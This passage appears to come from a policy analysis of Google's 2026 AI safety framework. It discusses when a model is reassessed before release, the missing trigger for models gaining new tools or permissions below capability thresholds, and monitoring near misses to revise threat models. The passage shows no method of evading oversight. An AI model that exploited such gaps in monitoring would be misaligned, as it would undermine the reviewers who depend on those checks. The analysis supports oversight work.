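Google's 2026 framework includes some of these triggers. Google reassesses a later version of a model before external release if that version has meaningful new capabilities that Google believes could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. But the framework sets no specific trigger for a model that receives new tools or permissions while staying below the thresholds, and several of the reviewers' routes to harm begin this way. Monitoring could reveal such a problem if Google also treats a near miss outside its threat models as a reason to revise them,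 even when the model's test scores have not changed.
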